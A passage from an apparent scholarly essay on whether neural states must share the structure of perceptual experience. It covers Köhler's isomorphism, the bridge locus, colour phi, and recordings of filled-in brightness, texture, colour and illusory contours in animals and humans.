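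Danique Jeurissen and colleagues reported in 2022 that silencing LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys clearly biased the monkeys' decisions at first. The bias faded within a session and from one session to the next, although the cells remained silent, apparently because other areas compensated. An experiment that averages over many trials could easily miss such an effect, though Katz and colleagues had looked for changes over trials and sessions and found none. MT may be similar, since Christopher Fetsch and colleagues found in 2018 that suppressing small groups of MT cells with light biased monkeys' judgements only temporarily.

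A lack of effect therefore doesn't prove that the brain wasn't using a signal, since it may have switched to another. But such switching wouldn't support the claim that each content has its own component. If other areas can take over from LIP within an hour or so, they either already carried the accumulated evidence or can quickly begin to. In both cases, the pairing between this content and a part of the brain isn't fixed.

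## Must a neural state resemble what is seen?

Silencing a brain area can show whether an animal needs that area for a judgement, but not what form the activity in it takes. Some vision scientists have thought that the form matters too. When we look at a white square on a black background, we experience the square as one piece, with sides that meet at corners, standing out from what is behind it. The boldest view is that some stage in the brain must have this same structure. If so, we could learn about the brain by carefully describing what we see.

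### Müller's axioms and Köhler's isomorphism

The physicist Ernst Mach proposed in 1865 that two mental processes are equal if and only if the corresponding physical processes are equal. In 1896 the psychologist Georg Müller expanded this into five "psychophysical axioms". According to one, if two grey patches look equal and a third looks lighter, the neural processes for the first two are equal and the process for the third is different. Müller meant the axioms as a working method for inferring brain processes from experience.

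Müller's axioms cover the order among different states, such as which ones are alike, but Wolfgang Köhler thought they left out the structure of an experience while someone is having it. Köhler was a founder of Gestalt psychology, which holds that we perceive organised wholes rather than collections of separate sensations. His principle of isomorphism requires an experience and the brain processes underlying it to have the same structure. For example, if we see three dots in a row, the process for the middle dot must in some way come between the processes for the other two.

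Pessoa, Thompson and Noë (1998) explain in *Finding out about filling-in* that Köhler's isomorphism principle concerned functional relations between brain processes, not their geometry. He applied it only to features like grouping and the relation of parts to wholes, not to qualities like brightness and colour. According to Vernazzani's *Psychoneural Isomorphism*, Köhler called the principle a postulate in 1938 and later a hypothesis that needed repeated testing.

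Köhler's principle differs from the one-to-one pairing in a content-isomorphic explanation. It starts from an experience, while a task analysis can include contents that nobody experiences, such as zero-crossings. It concerns relations like "between" and "in the same group", while the causal match concerns which contents the system uses to work out others. It also doesn't require separate components. Köhler thought the brain processes behind perception were more like a whirlpool than a circuit. A whirlpool has a centre and an edge, but we can't remove the centre without changing the rest.

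### Gold, tantalum and mica

Köhler proposed that when we see a figure, electric currents spread through the visual cortex as they would through salt water, and that the shape of the resulting electric field corresponds to the organisation of what we see. If he was right, a piece of metal in the cortex should short-circuit the currents, an insulator should block them, and either should distort what an animal sees.

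Karl Lashley, K. L. Chow and Josephine Semmes tested this on monkeys in 1951. They laid strips of gold foil on one monkey's visual cortex and pushed gold pins into another's. Both monkeys could still tell apart patterns they had learned before the operation. In more drastic experiments on cats, reported in 1955, Roger Sperry and colleagues made many cuts in the visual cortex and embedded tantalum wires in it. In other cats they inserted plates of mica, which doesn't conduct electricity. The cats kept most of their ability to distinguish shapes. Sperry had earlier cut the part of a monkey's cortex that controls the arm into vertical slices, with surprisingly little effect on coordination. He had concluded that places in the cortex interact almost entirely through the nerve fibres running beneath it.

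The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that currents spreading sideways through the cortex organise what we see. A defender of Köhler could reply that current flows around small obstacles, so a few pins might leave most of the field intact. This reply is less convincing for Sperry's cats, which had many cuts and wires.

These experiments don't refute isomorphism itself. The principle requires the brain to preserve functional relations, and cuts that spare the fibres beneath the cortex leave many of those relations in place. Köhler may have been wrong only about which physical process has the right structure. But if any process can count, the principle is very hard to test.

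### Linking propositions and the bridge locus

To draw conclusions about the brain from what people see, or the reverse, scientists need an assumption that connects the two. The vision scientist Davida Teller called such assumptions linking propositions. In 1984 she sorted the ones her colleagues used into five families:

- *Identity.* If two lights put the visual system in the same state, they look the same.
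- *Similarity.* Similar neural states go with similar experiences.
- *Mutual exclusivity.* Neural states that can't occur together go with experiences that can't occur together. Hering reasoned like this, in reverse, when he inferred opposed processes from the fact that nothing looks reddish green.
- *Simplicity.* Simple neural states go with simple experiences, as when Hering's red-green process is at zero for a unique yellow.
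- *Analogy.* If a neural process "looks like" a perceptual one, it is probably a major cause of it.

Köhler's principle is a special case of analogy, in which "looks like" means "has the same structure". Researchers often plot neural and perceptual data on similar axes and check whether the curves have the same shape. A match suggests where to look for the neural basis of a perception, but doesn't prove that it has been found. The vision scientist Christopher Tyler points out that brain scanners measure blood flow, which can closely parallel what people perceive, but nobody thinks that the blood carries the perception.

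Two lights that have exactly the same effect on the retina must look the same, because no later stage can distinguish them. But lights that affect the retina differently may also look the same, because a later stage may discard the difference. We could therefore safely infer identical neural states from identical appearances only at a stage whose activity determines what we see. Teller and Edward Pugh had named this stage the bridge locus in 1983. They defined it as the neurons whose activity is the immediate basis of visual perception. A particular perception requires a particular pattern of activity there, but doesn't require activity elsewhere in the visual system. They thought most of their colleagues would agree that the bridge locus isn't in the retina, because stimulating the right neurons directly would presumably make someone see even without a retina.

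### Analytic isomorphism

Suppose a row of points across two adjoining rectangles gives off these amounts of light, with the border in the middle:

50, 50, 50, 54, 58 | 42, 46, 50, 50, 50

The two rectangles differ only near the border. But in suitable conditions people see two uniform rectangles, with the left one brighter all over. This is the Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet effect. Cells in the retina respond mainly to changes in light, so they respond strongly near the border and weakly, to about the same degree, in the middle of each rectangle. Their activity therefore doesn't have the same shape as the step in brightness that people see.

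One could argue that some later stage must therefore have that shape, with uniformly high activity for the left rectangle and uniformly low activity for the right. The brain would have to spread the information at the border across both rectangles. This argument assumes what Pessoa and colleagues call analytic isomorphism, the view that an explanation of perception is adequate only if it includes a bridge locus where neural activity is isomorphic to the experience. They call it "analytic" because it is a requirement on explanations rather than an empirical finding. Its supporters usually mean a match in spatial layout, which is stricter than Köhler's principle.

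Their first objection, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that the requirement confuses content with vehicle. We each have a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but we don't notice a gap. The brain might represent the missing region point by point, or attach a single label to the whole region, such as "same as the surroundings". Or it might have no vehicle for the region, if later stages ignore the lack of signals from it. We can't tell which from the experience alone. Similarly, cells on either side of the border between the rectangles already carry enough information to specify which one is brighter.

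They also doubt that there is a bridge locus. Visual areas send signals forwards and backwards, so it isn't clear which stage would be last. Single cells respond to many attributes, and activity in widely separated places contributes to a perception. People can also recover abilities after brain damage, which suggests the link between an ability and a brain area can change. And if different neural states can produce the same kind of experience, as many philosophers think, there is no reason to expect them all to share its structure.

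Pessoa and colleagues think recordings and timing experiments support a spatial match for brightness, though not for texture. They object to assuming isomorphism in advance, and they give a historical example of the harm this can do. Mach noticed that where a surface changes gradually from dark to light, people see a thin dark band at one end of the gradient and a bright band at the other. He inferred that neighbouring cells in the retina inhibit each other, and recordings later showed activity with peaks and troughs much like the bands. But the same mechanism should produce the strongest bands at sharp edges, where people see none. Pessoa and colleagues think researchers overlooked this problem for more than a hundred years because the resemblance was so striking.

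### Todorović and Van Gulick reply

The psychologist Dejan Todorović, whose work on the rectangles is one of the article's main targets, replied in a commentary published with it. He argues that a bridge locus could be spread over several areas, because two distant but strongly connected cells may be closer in function than two neighbours. He also suggests replacing "must be isomorphic" with "are isomorphic". This turns the supposed dogma into an ordinary hypothesis, and the existence of alternatives doesn't refute it. He thinks this hypothesis is better than Dennett's, because nobody has explained what cells do when the brain "attaches a label" or "jumps to a conclusion".

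Todorović adds that a ban on inferring neural states from experience would have ruled out some excellent science, such as Helmholtz's inference from colour mixing to three kinds of receptor and Mach's inference from his bands to inhibition in the retina. These examples support using isomorphism to generate hypotheses, but not requiring it. Helmholtz's mixing data were compatible with other sets of receptors, and the inhibition Mach inferred exists but doesn't fully explain his bands.

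Pessoa and colleagues accept the change from "must be" to "are", so little of this dispute remains. They and Todorović still disagree about which hypothesis to try first. Todorović thinks it simplest to expect the same kind of neural pattern whenever people see a step in brightness, whatever its size or position. That is reasonable, but the pattern could be the same every time without having the shape of a step, just as the word "step" always has the same letters without looking like a step.

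The philosopher Robert Van Gulick defends a weaker requirement. He defines the bridge locus as whatever neural state is sufficient for an experience on a given occasion. This state can be in one place or spread across the brain, and it can vary between occasions. He requires only that we can map features of the experience onto features of the state, and these needn't be spatial features. Without such a mapping, he argues, it would be a mystery why that state produces that experience.

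Pessoa and colleagues accept much of this too. But they insist that a neural state is sufficient only when it belongs to a working nervous system, in a body, in an environment, and they doubt that neural facts alone can explain every feature of perception. For example, language and culture may affect how people divide up colours. Van Gulick asks how a mapping as broad as his could fail to exist. That breadth makes his version hard to deny, but it also means we learn little from it about any particular brain. It doesn't require a separate component for each feature of an experience, or even that later stages use the neural state's features.

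### Lehar's argument from information

Lehar (2003), in *Gestalt isomorphism and the primacy of subjective conscious experience*, defends the strong claim that Todorović and Van Gulick gave up. Starting from Müller, Lehar argues that the brain encodes every experience in some physical state, so an experience can't contain more information than that state does. Since we experience solid objects in a three-dimensional space, Lehar concludes that the brain must contain a fully spatial, three-dimensional model of the world. Lehar compares the brain to a computer, which can't hold data with more dimensions than its physical state explicitly expresses.

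The premise about information is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A picture of a uniformly red square, 100 points wide and 100 points high, can be stored as 10,000 separate colour values or as a short instruction giving the colour, position and side length. Both contain all the information needed to draw the square, but only the first has a part for each point. The comparison with computers also counts against Lehar. A program can store a three-dimensional scene in memory whose addresses form a single numbered sequence. It can calculate from the addresses which points in the scene are neighbours, even if those points are stored far apart.

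Lehar could reply that "explicitly" excludes such cases. But then he would be assuming that the brain uses one particular format, which is what his argument was supposed to prove. Pessoa and colleagues add that the evidence points to many specialised maps for guiding different movements, rather than one uniform model of space.

### A spot that changes colour too early

The difference between content and vehicle is easiest to see with time. In 1976 the psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau published experiments on an illusion now known as colour phi. A red spot appears for 150 milliseconds, and after a 50-millisecond gap a green spot appears a short distance away for another 150 milliseconds. People see a single spot move from the first place to the second and abruptly turn green about halfway across.

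The green light comes on 200 milliseconds after the red one. If the spot seems to be halfway across in the middle of the gap between flashes, it seems to turn green at about 175 milliseconds, before any green light has reached the eye. The brain can't be guessing the colour, because the experimenter could have chosen another.

Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued in 1992 that this illusion seems paradoxical only if we assume that the brain must represent events in the order in which they seem to happen. A historian can write about the end of a war before its beginning, and readers will still learn which came first. In the same way, the brain could register the green spot before arriving at the content "it turned green on the way". A neural state can therefore represent a time other than the one at which it occurs.

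One objection is that the brain might delay the whole experience. If some stage is delayed until the green spot has arrived, it can represent red, the change and green in that order, and its activity will match the experience. In 2021 Lars Keuninckx and Axel Cleeremans showed that even a small simulated network can produce a "ghost" response that falls between its responses to two real stimuli, in both time and place. So colour phi shows only that we can't infer the order of neural events from the order of experienced ones, not that the two orders differ. That is still enough to undermine isomorphism as a requirement.

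Dennett and Kinsbourne also drew a bolder conclusion, that there is no fact about whether the brain edits the sequence before or after we experience it. If the editing comes after, we first experience a plain red spot followed by a green one, and the brain immediately revises our memory. They held that there is no fact of the matter because both accounts predict the same reports and behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block replied that this begs the question against anyone who thinks there is more to an experience than its effects on thought, memory and behaviour. Block may be right, but his objection applies only to the bolder conclusion. The distinction between the two kinds of time doesn't depend on there being a precise moment at which a content becomes conscious.

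The barn owl's brain represents time first by the timing of spikes and then, in the nucleus laminaris, by the position of the most active cells in a map. Reading this map requires knowing which cells are firing, but not which fired first. Position can therefore represent time as well as spike timing can, as long as the process is fast enough for the owl to turn before its prey moves away.

Colour phi also shows why a content-isomorphic explanation must distinguish the order in which events seem to happen from the order in which the brain works them out. In the experience, the spot turns green and then arrives at the second place. But the brain has to work out the change of colour from the flash at the second place, so the arrow in a task analysis runs from the event that seems later to the one that seems earlier. If the arrows followed the order of the experience, the causal match would fail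 even in a mechanism with a separate component for each content.

### Matching an experience in content

One way to avoid these confusions is to require only that vehicles have the same content as experiences, not that they resemble them. Many researchers look for the "neural correlates of consciousness", the smallest neural systems whose activity is sufficient for particular experiences. The philosopher David Chalmers defines the correlate of a content as a minimal neural system whose representation of that content is sufficient, under suitable conditions, for the content to be conscious. In *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?*, Noë and Thompson (2004) call the search for such systems the matching-content doctrine and argue against it.

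Its best evidence comes from binocular rivalry. If one eye sees a butterfly and the other a sunburst pattern, people see the two images alternate every few seconds, although the stimulus stays the same. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to report which image they saw, and recorded from single cells as they did so. In area MT, the activity of 22% of the cells changed with the monkeys' reports, but half of those cells fired when the monkey did *not* report seeing their preferred direction of motion. In the early visual areas V1 and V2 and the later area V4 combined, the activity of about a third of the cells changed with the report. In the inferior temporal cortex and a neighbouring region, which respond to complex objects, 90% of the cells fired only around the times when the monkey reported seeing the cells' preferred image.

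Noë and Thompson argue that a cell's response can agree with an experience without having the same content, as when a cell that prefers butterflies fires while a monkey sees one. A photograph of birds in a blue sky agrees with the sentence "there are birds in a blue sky", but it also includes the exact shade of blue and the arrangement of the birds. In their view, an experience differs from a cell's receptive field in a similar way. We see the butterfly against a background, and it is hard to imagine seeing it without one. We also see it from a point of view, at a certain place in relation to our bodies, and as something we can explore. When a cat sits behind a picket fence, we have a sense of the whole cat, partly because we know that moving our heads will bring the hidden parts into view.

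Chalmers has a general argument for expecting a match. The contents of consciousness correspond closely to the contents available for speech and controlling behaviour, so some part of the system must make them available, and that part will represent them. Noë and Thompson reply that "available" is ambiguous. If it means available to the person, it doesn't follow that any part of the brain has the same content. If it means available to other parts of the brain, the claim is empirical and still needs evidence.

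Vernazzani reports that the mathematician Jean Petitot rejects their argument because it concerns single cells. Petitot thinks the structure of an experience emerges in large populations of cells, which could represent an object and its background together. Even some single cells respond to more than an isolated feature. In 2000 Hong Zhou, Howard Friedman and Rüdiger von der Heydt found cells in the monkey visual cortex whose response to an edge depends on which side the figure is on. This is evidence that the visual system represents a relation between figure and background, though not that it represents everything in the experience.

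Noë and Thompson are also not very convincing when they say that a neural system couldn't represent a butterfly's position relative to the animal unless the system itself experienced things from a point of view. A note reading "the keys are on your left" represents a position relative to its reader without experiencing anything, and cells in a barn owl's midbrain represent the direction of a sound relative to the owl's head in the same sense. Noë and Thompson are more convincing about exploration, since a sense of what we could see by moving seems to depend on much more than one group of visual cells.

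Most content-isomorphic explanations could still hold even if this argument is correct, because the carrying condition concerns only the contents in the task analysis, such as "edge here" or "66 microseconds", not the full content of an experience. The argument applies mainly to theories like Hering's, which take their list of contents from how things look.

### Isomorphism as a sign of robustness

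Petitot has also developed the most detailed mathematical version of isomorphism. The philosopher Edmund Husserl had described how we see regions as separate when a quality such as colour changes abruptly between them. Petitot models this with a fibration, a mathematical structure that attaches to each point in visual space the set of all values the quality could have there. The primary visual cortex has a similar arrangement, at least for orientation, because each small patch contains cells for the whole range of orientations at one place in the visual field. Petitot therefore uses fibrations to model both, and claims that this explains the structure of what we see.

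Vernazzani thinks the isomorphism is real but doesn't explain anything. It holds between two mathematical models, not directly between an experience and a brain, and like any isomorphism, it depends on which relations we choose to include. In topology, which ignores stretching and bending, a coffee mug has the same structure as a doughnut, but the mug's shape doesn't explain the doughnut's. To explain how cells produce an experience, we would have to describe what the cells do and how they interact. Isomorphism also didn't lead researchers to the relevant cells, which physiologists had to find by experiment before Petitot could model them.

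Vernazzani suggests a more modest use, which is to check people's descriptions of their own experiences. These descriptions are often unreliable, so it can be unclear whether an effect is real or comes from the way people describe it. One example is neon colour spreading, in which coloured line segments seem to tint the blank space between them. Scientists have more confidence in a phenomenon when different methods give the same result, which philosophers call robustness. If one group modelled what people see, another modelled the neural activity, and both arrived at the same structure, this would be evidence that the description is accurate.

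The proposal depends on the two groups working independently. Petitot's models don't clearly meet this condition, since he started with a structure suited to Husserl's description and then applied it to the cortex. The evidence would be stronger if the neural modellers didn't know which structure to look for, and if their methods could easily have produced a different one. Even then, agreement between the groups would support the description of what people see, but it wouldn't show that each part of it has its own component in the brain.

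## Filled-in surfaces and illusory contours: what the recordings show

When people see a colour or an edge that isn't in the stimulus, physiologists can check whether any cells respond as though it were there. A useful case is the Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet figure, with its two rectangles that differ only near their border. In the earlier example, the light along a row of points was

50, 50, 50, 54, 58 | 42, 46, 50, 50, 50,

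and the left rectangle looked brighter all over. The difference disappears if we cover the border.

To see why the border matters so much, suppose that cells early in the visual system subtract the average of a point's two neighbours from the point itself. For this figure they produce

0, 0, −2, 0, 10 | −10, 0, 2, 0, 0.

For two rectangles that really differ, with 60 on the left and 40 on the right, they produce

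0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | −10, 0, 0, 0, 0.

The results are almost the same, so a later stage that receives only these signals could easily respond to the figure as it would to a real step. But this doesn't explain how the brain gets from a signal at the border to a content about the whole surface.

### Spreading activity or a signal at the edge

In 1987 Todorović divided explanations of the figure into two kinds. In an "isomorphistic" explanation, activity spreads from the border across each rectangle until the neural pattern has the same shape as the step people see. In a non-isomorphistic explanation, the activity near the border is enough to explain why people see the step. Floyd Ratliff and Lawrence Sirovich had defended a non-isomorphistic explanation in 1978. According to Pessoa and colleagues, they argued that the activity beside the edge might be the final stage, and that nobody should add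 a filling-in stage without physiological evidence.

The explanations make different predictions about a cell whose receptive field lies well inside the left rectangle, such as at the second point. The early signal there is 0, as it is at the corresponding point on the right. If signals spread evenly within each rectangle but can't cross the border, the five values on the left, which add up to 8, settle at 1.6 each, and those on the right settle at −1.6. The cell should begin to respond after a delay, and the delay should be longer for cells farther from the border. If we swap the light and dark sides of the border, the cell's response should change from 1.6 to −1.6, which we can think of as firing below its resting rate. If the edge signal is enough without spreading, the cell should stay at 0 in both versions.

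They also differ in how contents pair with components. A task analysis of the figure would include at least "there is a border here" and "the left surface is brighter". If activity spreads, cells at the border can carry the first content and cells inside the surface the second. If the edge signal is enough, the same cells carry both, and the mapping fails the separateness condition unless we count different aspects of their activity as different components.

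A response from inside the surface wouldn't prove that activity had spread, because some cells collect signals from a wide area and might detect the border directly. Swapping the light and dark sides of the border also helps here, because a cell that responds the same way to both versions is detecting the border, not the brightness.

### Dennett and the blind spot

Dennett thinks isomorphistic explanations give the brain unnecessary work. Once it has judged that a region is red all over, it doesn't also need to represent red at every point, just as a colouring book can print one number in a region instead of colouring it in. He describes the brain's job as "finding out" rather than filling in. For the blind spot, he suggests that the brain may not need even a label like that number, because the visual cortex has never received signals from that part of the retina and so has no reason to notice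 that they are missing.

The philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran replied in 1993 that experiments had to decide the matter and that the evidence was against Dennett. For example, if the hole of a ring falls entirely within the blind spot, people see a solid disc, which stands out immediately from a group of other rings. They took this as a sign that the brain fills in the hole at an early visual stage. Dennett could say that a label reading "disc" might also make it stand out, but he would then be giving up the claim that the brain merely ignores the gap.

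Recordings also count against that claim. In 1992 Mario Fiorani and colleagues recorded from anaesthetised monkeys, in the part of the primary visual cortex (V1) that corresponds to one eye's blind spot. About 20% of the cells responded to stimuli presented to that eye. Some responded when a long bar swept across the whole blind spot, but weakly or not at all to a bar on only one side. Hidehiko Komatsu and colleagues later found cells in the deep layers of macaque V1 whose activity depended on what would fill in the blind spot. *Filled/non-filled pairs* (Hopkins and McQueen, 2021) describes these cells as having large receptive fields that extend beyond the blind spot. The cells are vehicles for content about the missing region, but with such large receptive fields they can't easily provide a separate value for each point in it.

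In 1993, Dennett himself proposed a good test: look for effects that depend on the brain having represented the missing detail and not just the conclusion. Ikuya Murakami reported such an effect in 1995. After watching something move, people see stationary dots drift the other way. Murakami had people look with one eye at motion that filled in across its blind spot, then tested the corresponding place in the other eye's view, where there is no blind spot. The aftereffect appeared there too. In 1980, however, Geoff Cumming and Helen Friend had found that filled-in stripes did not seem to contribute to a similar aftereffect of tilt. Pessoa and colleagues suggest that the stripes might fill in at a later stage than the one responsible for the aftereffect. This is possible, and it makes filling-in hard to refute with a null result.

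### Cells that follow brightness

If brightness spreads inwards from a border, it should take longer to cover a larger surface. Michael Paradiso and Ken Nakayama tested this in 1991 by flashing a bright disc for 16 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of thin lines or a circle. When the second pattern came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the disc, the middle of the disc looked much darker, as if the new contours had blocked brightness from spreading inwards. Patterns shown after more than 100 milliseconds had little effect. The delay that produced the most darkening was longer when the brightness had farther to travel, which suggests a speed of 110 to 150 degrees of visual angle a second. (One degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.) At that speed, brightness would take 40 to 55 milliseconds to travel 6 degrees.

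This is a problem for the idea that the brain attaches one label to the whole disc, because there is no obvious reason for attaching a label to take longer when the disc is larger.

In 1996 Andrew Rossi, Cynthia Rittenhouse and Paradiso looked for cells that respond to brightness in the primary visual cortex of cats. They covered each cell's receptive field with an unchanging grey and made the areas on either side alternately lighter and darker. People viewing such a display see the grey seem to change in the opposite direction. A significant proportion of the cells responded in a way that matched this illusory change. Their responses weakened when the sides changed faster than about one cycle a second, and people also stop seeing the illusion when the changes are too fast. When the researchers changed the light in the receptive field itself, faster changes produced larger responses, so it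 is unlikely that stray light from the sides was driving the cells.

Rossi and Paradiso later compared several stages of the visual system. According to *A Neurodynamical Model of Brightness Induction in V1*, the activity of retinal cells never matched the illusory brightness. A few cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus and many in the primary visual cortex followed the changes at the sides, even though these began 3 to 7 degrees beyond the edge of the receptive field. This is fairly good evidence that some cortical cells are sensitive to surface brightness, but it doesn't show how the signal reached them or whether later stages use it.

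Weil and Rees (2011), in *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in*, review two studies in which another group recorded responses to the Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet figure itself. In cats, the illusory brightness affected cells in area 18 (the second visual area) and, to a lesser extent, area 17 (V1). In macaques, regions of V2 called thin stripes responded to both real and illusory changes in brightness, while the V1 regions the group examined responded only to real ones. So V2 has a candidate component for this figure, but the macaque results don't support a match in V1.

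The candidate might also have nothing to do with spreading. In 2003, Steven Dakin and Peter Bex added random variations in light to the figure's uniform areas, which should have disrupted any activity spreading across them, but the illusion hardly changed. They proposed that the visual system instead amplifies the figure's weak coarse-scale variations until the mixture of fine and coarse detail resembles that of a natural scene. If so, a cell inside the rectangle could respond to the brightness without activity spreading from the border.

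In 2006 Frans Cornelissen and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, while people watched a surface that seemed to change because its surroundings changed. They found no matching changes in the parts of V1 and V2 that correspond to the surface. But edges affected activity far into those parts, and the researchers suggested that the supposed brightness cells might be responding to distant edges.

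An fMRI signal combines the activity of many cells, so it could miss a small group that follows brightness. It could also miss changes in cells that respond to light and cells that respond to dark if those changes cancel out. Mazade, Jin and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they cancel out. In *Cortical mechanisms of visual brightness*, they report that the average response in cat visual cortex to a large uniform surface increases with the surface's brightness. If human cortex works the same way, and cells treat a filled-in surface like a real one, the average should have changed in Cornelissen's experiment too.

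The match for brightness is therefore plausible but unproven. It would be much less plausible if the candidate cells responded the same way after an experimenter swapped the light and dark sides of the border, or if silencing the cells left the illusion unchanged.

### Texture and colour

The best match between the time courses of neural activity and filling-in comes from experiments with texture. If we stare at one point while a textured pattern with a blank hole in it sits off to the side, the texture seems to cover the hole after a few seconds. Peter De Weerd and colleagues studied this in 1995 with holes centred 8 degrees from where people were looking. As they enlarged the hole from 1 to 12.8 degrees, people took steadily longer to see it fill in.

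The researchers then showed the same patterns to two awake rhesus monkeys, with the hole centred on the receptive field of each cell they recorded. At first, cells in V2 and the neighbouring area V3 fired less than they did for a texture with no hole. Over several seconds, some of them increased their firing to a similar level. This happened at about the time people would report that the hole had disappeared, and it took longer for larger holes.

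These cells seem to carry the content "texture here" when there is no texture in their receptive fields. But the monkeys were rewarded for keeping their eyes still, not for reporting what they saw, so the comparison depends on human reports. If a monkey could signal when the hole disappeared, and the cells' activity rose just as much on trials when the hole stayed visible to it, this would count against the match. The experiment also doesn't show whether activity spread inwards. Researchers could test this by checking whether cells near the edge of the hole increase their firing before cells at its centre.

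Charles Gilbert and colleagues suggested another mechanism. When they covered part of a cat's visual field and stimulated the area around it, the receptive fields of cells in the covered part grew to about five times their original area. Such cells would respond to the surrounding texture as if it were inside the covered part. But the growth took about ten minutes, while people see texture fill in within seconds. Gregory DeAngelis and colleagues found no change in receptive field size in a similar experiment, only changes in how strongly some cells responded.

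Colour gives a different result. In 1963 John Krauskopf showed people a green disc inside a red ring and used a device to keep the border between them at a fixed place on the retina. The border faded, and people saw a single large red disc even though green light still reached the eye. If this filling-in is isomorphistic, cells with receptive fields inside the disc should switch from their response to green to their response to red.

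von der Heydt, Friedman and Zhou (2003), in *Searching for the neural mechanisms of color filling-in*, looked for this change in V1 and V2 while monkeys viewed a disc that fills in with the colour around it. According to Hopkins and McQueen, the activity of cells with receptive fields inside the disc stayed the same during filling-in. This is just what we would expect if signals at the border determine the colour people see. Cornelissen's imaging experiments also failed to find filled-in colour in the early visual areas. Cells in later areas could still change with the filled-in colour. If recordings there also showed cells responding to the disc's original colour while the monkey reported the new one, an isomorphistic explanation would have few places left to look.

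But not all colour filling-in behaves the same way. In the watercolour illusion, a thin coloured line seems to tint the whole area it encloses. In 2018, Peggy Gerardin and colleagues linked this effect to the upper part of human V3, and real surface colour to lower parts of V4 and the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to shapes. In an imaging study that Weil and Rees cite, neon colour spreading was associated with activity in V1.

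Cheng (2024), in *Deciphering the Neural Representations of Visual Illusions*, found differences even between two versions of neon colour spreading. Cheng trained statistical models to translate brain activity into the features of an artificial network, using activity from people looking at ordinary photographs. A second program turned the features into pictures. For one version of the illusion, the illusory colour appeared in pictures reconstructed from every visual area. Pictures from early areas showed precise boundaries, and those from later areas showed filled surfaces. For the other version, the colour was clear only in pictures from later areas.

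To check whether the artificial network had added the illusion itself, Cheng found units in the network that respond to red. These units didn't respond to illusory red, so the colour in the pictures probably came from the brain activity. Like other decoding, though, this doesn't show which areas the brain relies on to see the colour.

### Cells for contours that aren't there

The evidence for matching components is stronger for illusory contours. In the Kanizsa triangle, three black discs with wedges cut out make people see the edges of a white triangle, including the parts that cross blank paper. Similar contours appear where many parallel lines end along the same path.

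In 1984, Rüdiger von der Heydt, Esther Peterhans and Günter Baumgartner recorded from cells in area V2 of alert macaques. Almost half the cells they examined responded both to real bars or edges and to an illusory contour made by line endings. A typical cell gave no response to two or three lines but responded more strongly as the researchers added lines, so it was not just detecting individual lines. In another test, two dark shapes had notches that together suggested the outline of a bar. Responses fell as the notches moved apart, and fell a great deal when only one notch remained. People's impressions of a contour weaken under the same conditions.

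There is also psychological evidence that the brain treats real and illusory contours alike. After people look at tilted lines for a while, upright lines seem to tilt the other way. This happens even when the tilted lines are real and the upright ones are illusory, or vice versa.

This evidence supports a component that carries the content "contour here", but not one that carries "illusory contour here". A cell that responds to both real and illusory contours gives later stages no information about which kind is present, although people can usually tell when they look closely. Von der Heydt and colleagues used the term "anomalous contours" for a property of the stimulus, and avoided claiming that they had found cells for perceiving illusions.

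### Which comes first?

In a simple task analysis of the Kanizsa triangle, the brain finds the real edges of the discs, connects them into a complete outline, and then fills in the surface inside. If this analysis matches the mechanism, activity for the outline should come before activity for the surface, and changes to the outline should affect the surface.

Cox and Maier (2015), in *Serial versus parallel processing in mid-level vision*, describe evidence on both sides. If people stare at a shape's flickering outline and the solid shape then appears in the same place, they can't see it at all for several seconds. The flicker should have tired only the cells that respond to the outline, which suggests that the surface depends on them. But people can also see surfaces without clear boundaries, such as a patch of brightness that fades into its background, and can see some illusory contours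 without any change in brightness inside them. Recordings from V4 in macaques are harder to fit to the three steps. Cells whose most sensitive region was on the illusory surface began responding to the figure at the same time as cells centred on its contour, or perhaps slightly earlier.

Responses to illusory contours can also appear in a later brain area before an earlier one. Tai Sing Lee and My Nguyen recorded from monkeys in 2001 and found responses to the contours of Kanizsa figures in V2 after 70 to 95 milliseconds, and in V1 only after 100 to 200. Visual signals reach V1 before V2, so V2 was probably sending information about the contours back to V1. Peter Kok and colleagues reported in 2016 that an illusory triangle activated the deep layers of human V1, where many signals from later areas arrive, while real shapes activated all the layers.

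Other researchers have used brief magnetic pulses to disrupt brain activity while people tried to distinguish Kanizsa figures. Performance suffered when a pulse reached the lateral occipital complex about 100 milliseconds after the figure appeared, or V1 and V2 after about 160. This is evidence that people need both the lateral occipital complex and the early areas for the task, and that V1 and V2 do some of their processing after the lateral occipital complex. A task analysis with arrows in only one direction would leave out this later processing. We could add arrows going back, but then we would need evidence about what each contributes.

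### Stimulating the cells for a contour

The work on monkeys shows which cells respond to illusory contours, but not how they affect other cells. Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, tested this effect in mouse V1 by activating chosen cells with light. Mice are a reasonable choice because, in other experiments, mice trained to distinguish the orientations of real edges could apply what they learned to illusory ones.

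A cell that responds to a picture containing an illusory bar might be responding only to one of the shapes around the bar. To rule this out, the researchers used two pictures with illusory bars at different angles, then made two more by swapping their lower halves. Every shape from the first pair appeared in the second pair, but the illusory bars were gone. About 4.3% of the cells in the upper layers of V1 responded to one of the pictures with a bar but to neither picture without one. The researchers named these cells "IC-encoders", for illusory contour, and named cells that responded to the individual shapes "segment responders".

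Some cells will pass a test like this by chance, but in a different test the IC-encoders also preferred, on average, single real lines at the same angle as their illusory bar. Many had receptive fields outside the gap where the bar seemed to be. They also appeared to receive more connections from later visual areas than segment responders did, though the researchers inferred these connections from spike timing.

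The researchers then trained a statistical model to identify which of the four pictures a mouse was looking at from its V1 activity. They tested the model on new pictures with real bars, which overlapped equally with two of the original four, one with an illusory bar and one without. The model classified the new pictures as the one with the illusory bar 51% of the time and as the one without it 22% of the time, although the two rates should have been equal if V1 cells responded only to what was physically present. This preference was absent in layer 4, the layer of V1 that receives most of the signals from the thalamus. In the upper layers, the preference disappeared when the researchers set the activity of the IC-encoders to zero in the model's input. It remained in a new model that used only IC-encoders, on average 30 of the nearly 2,000 cells in view.

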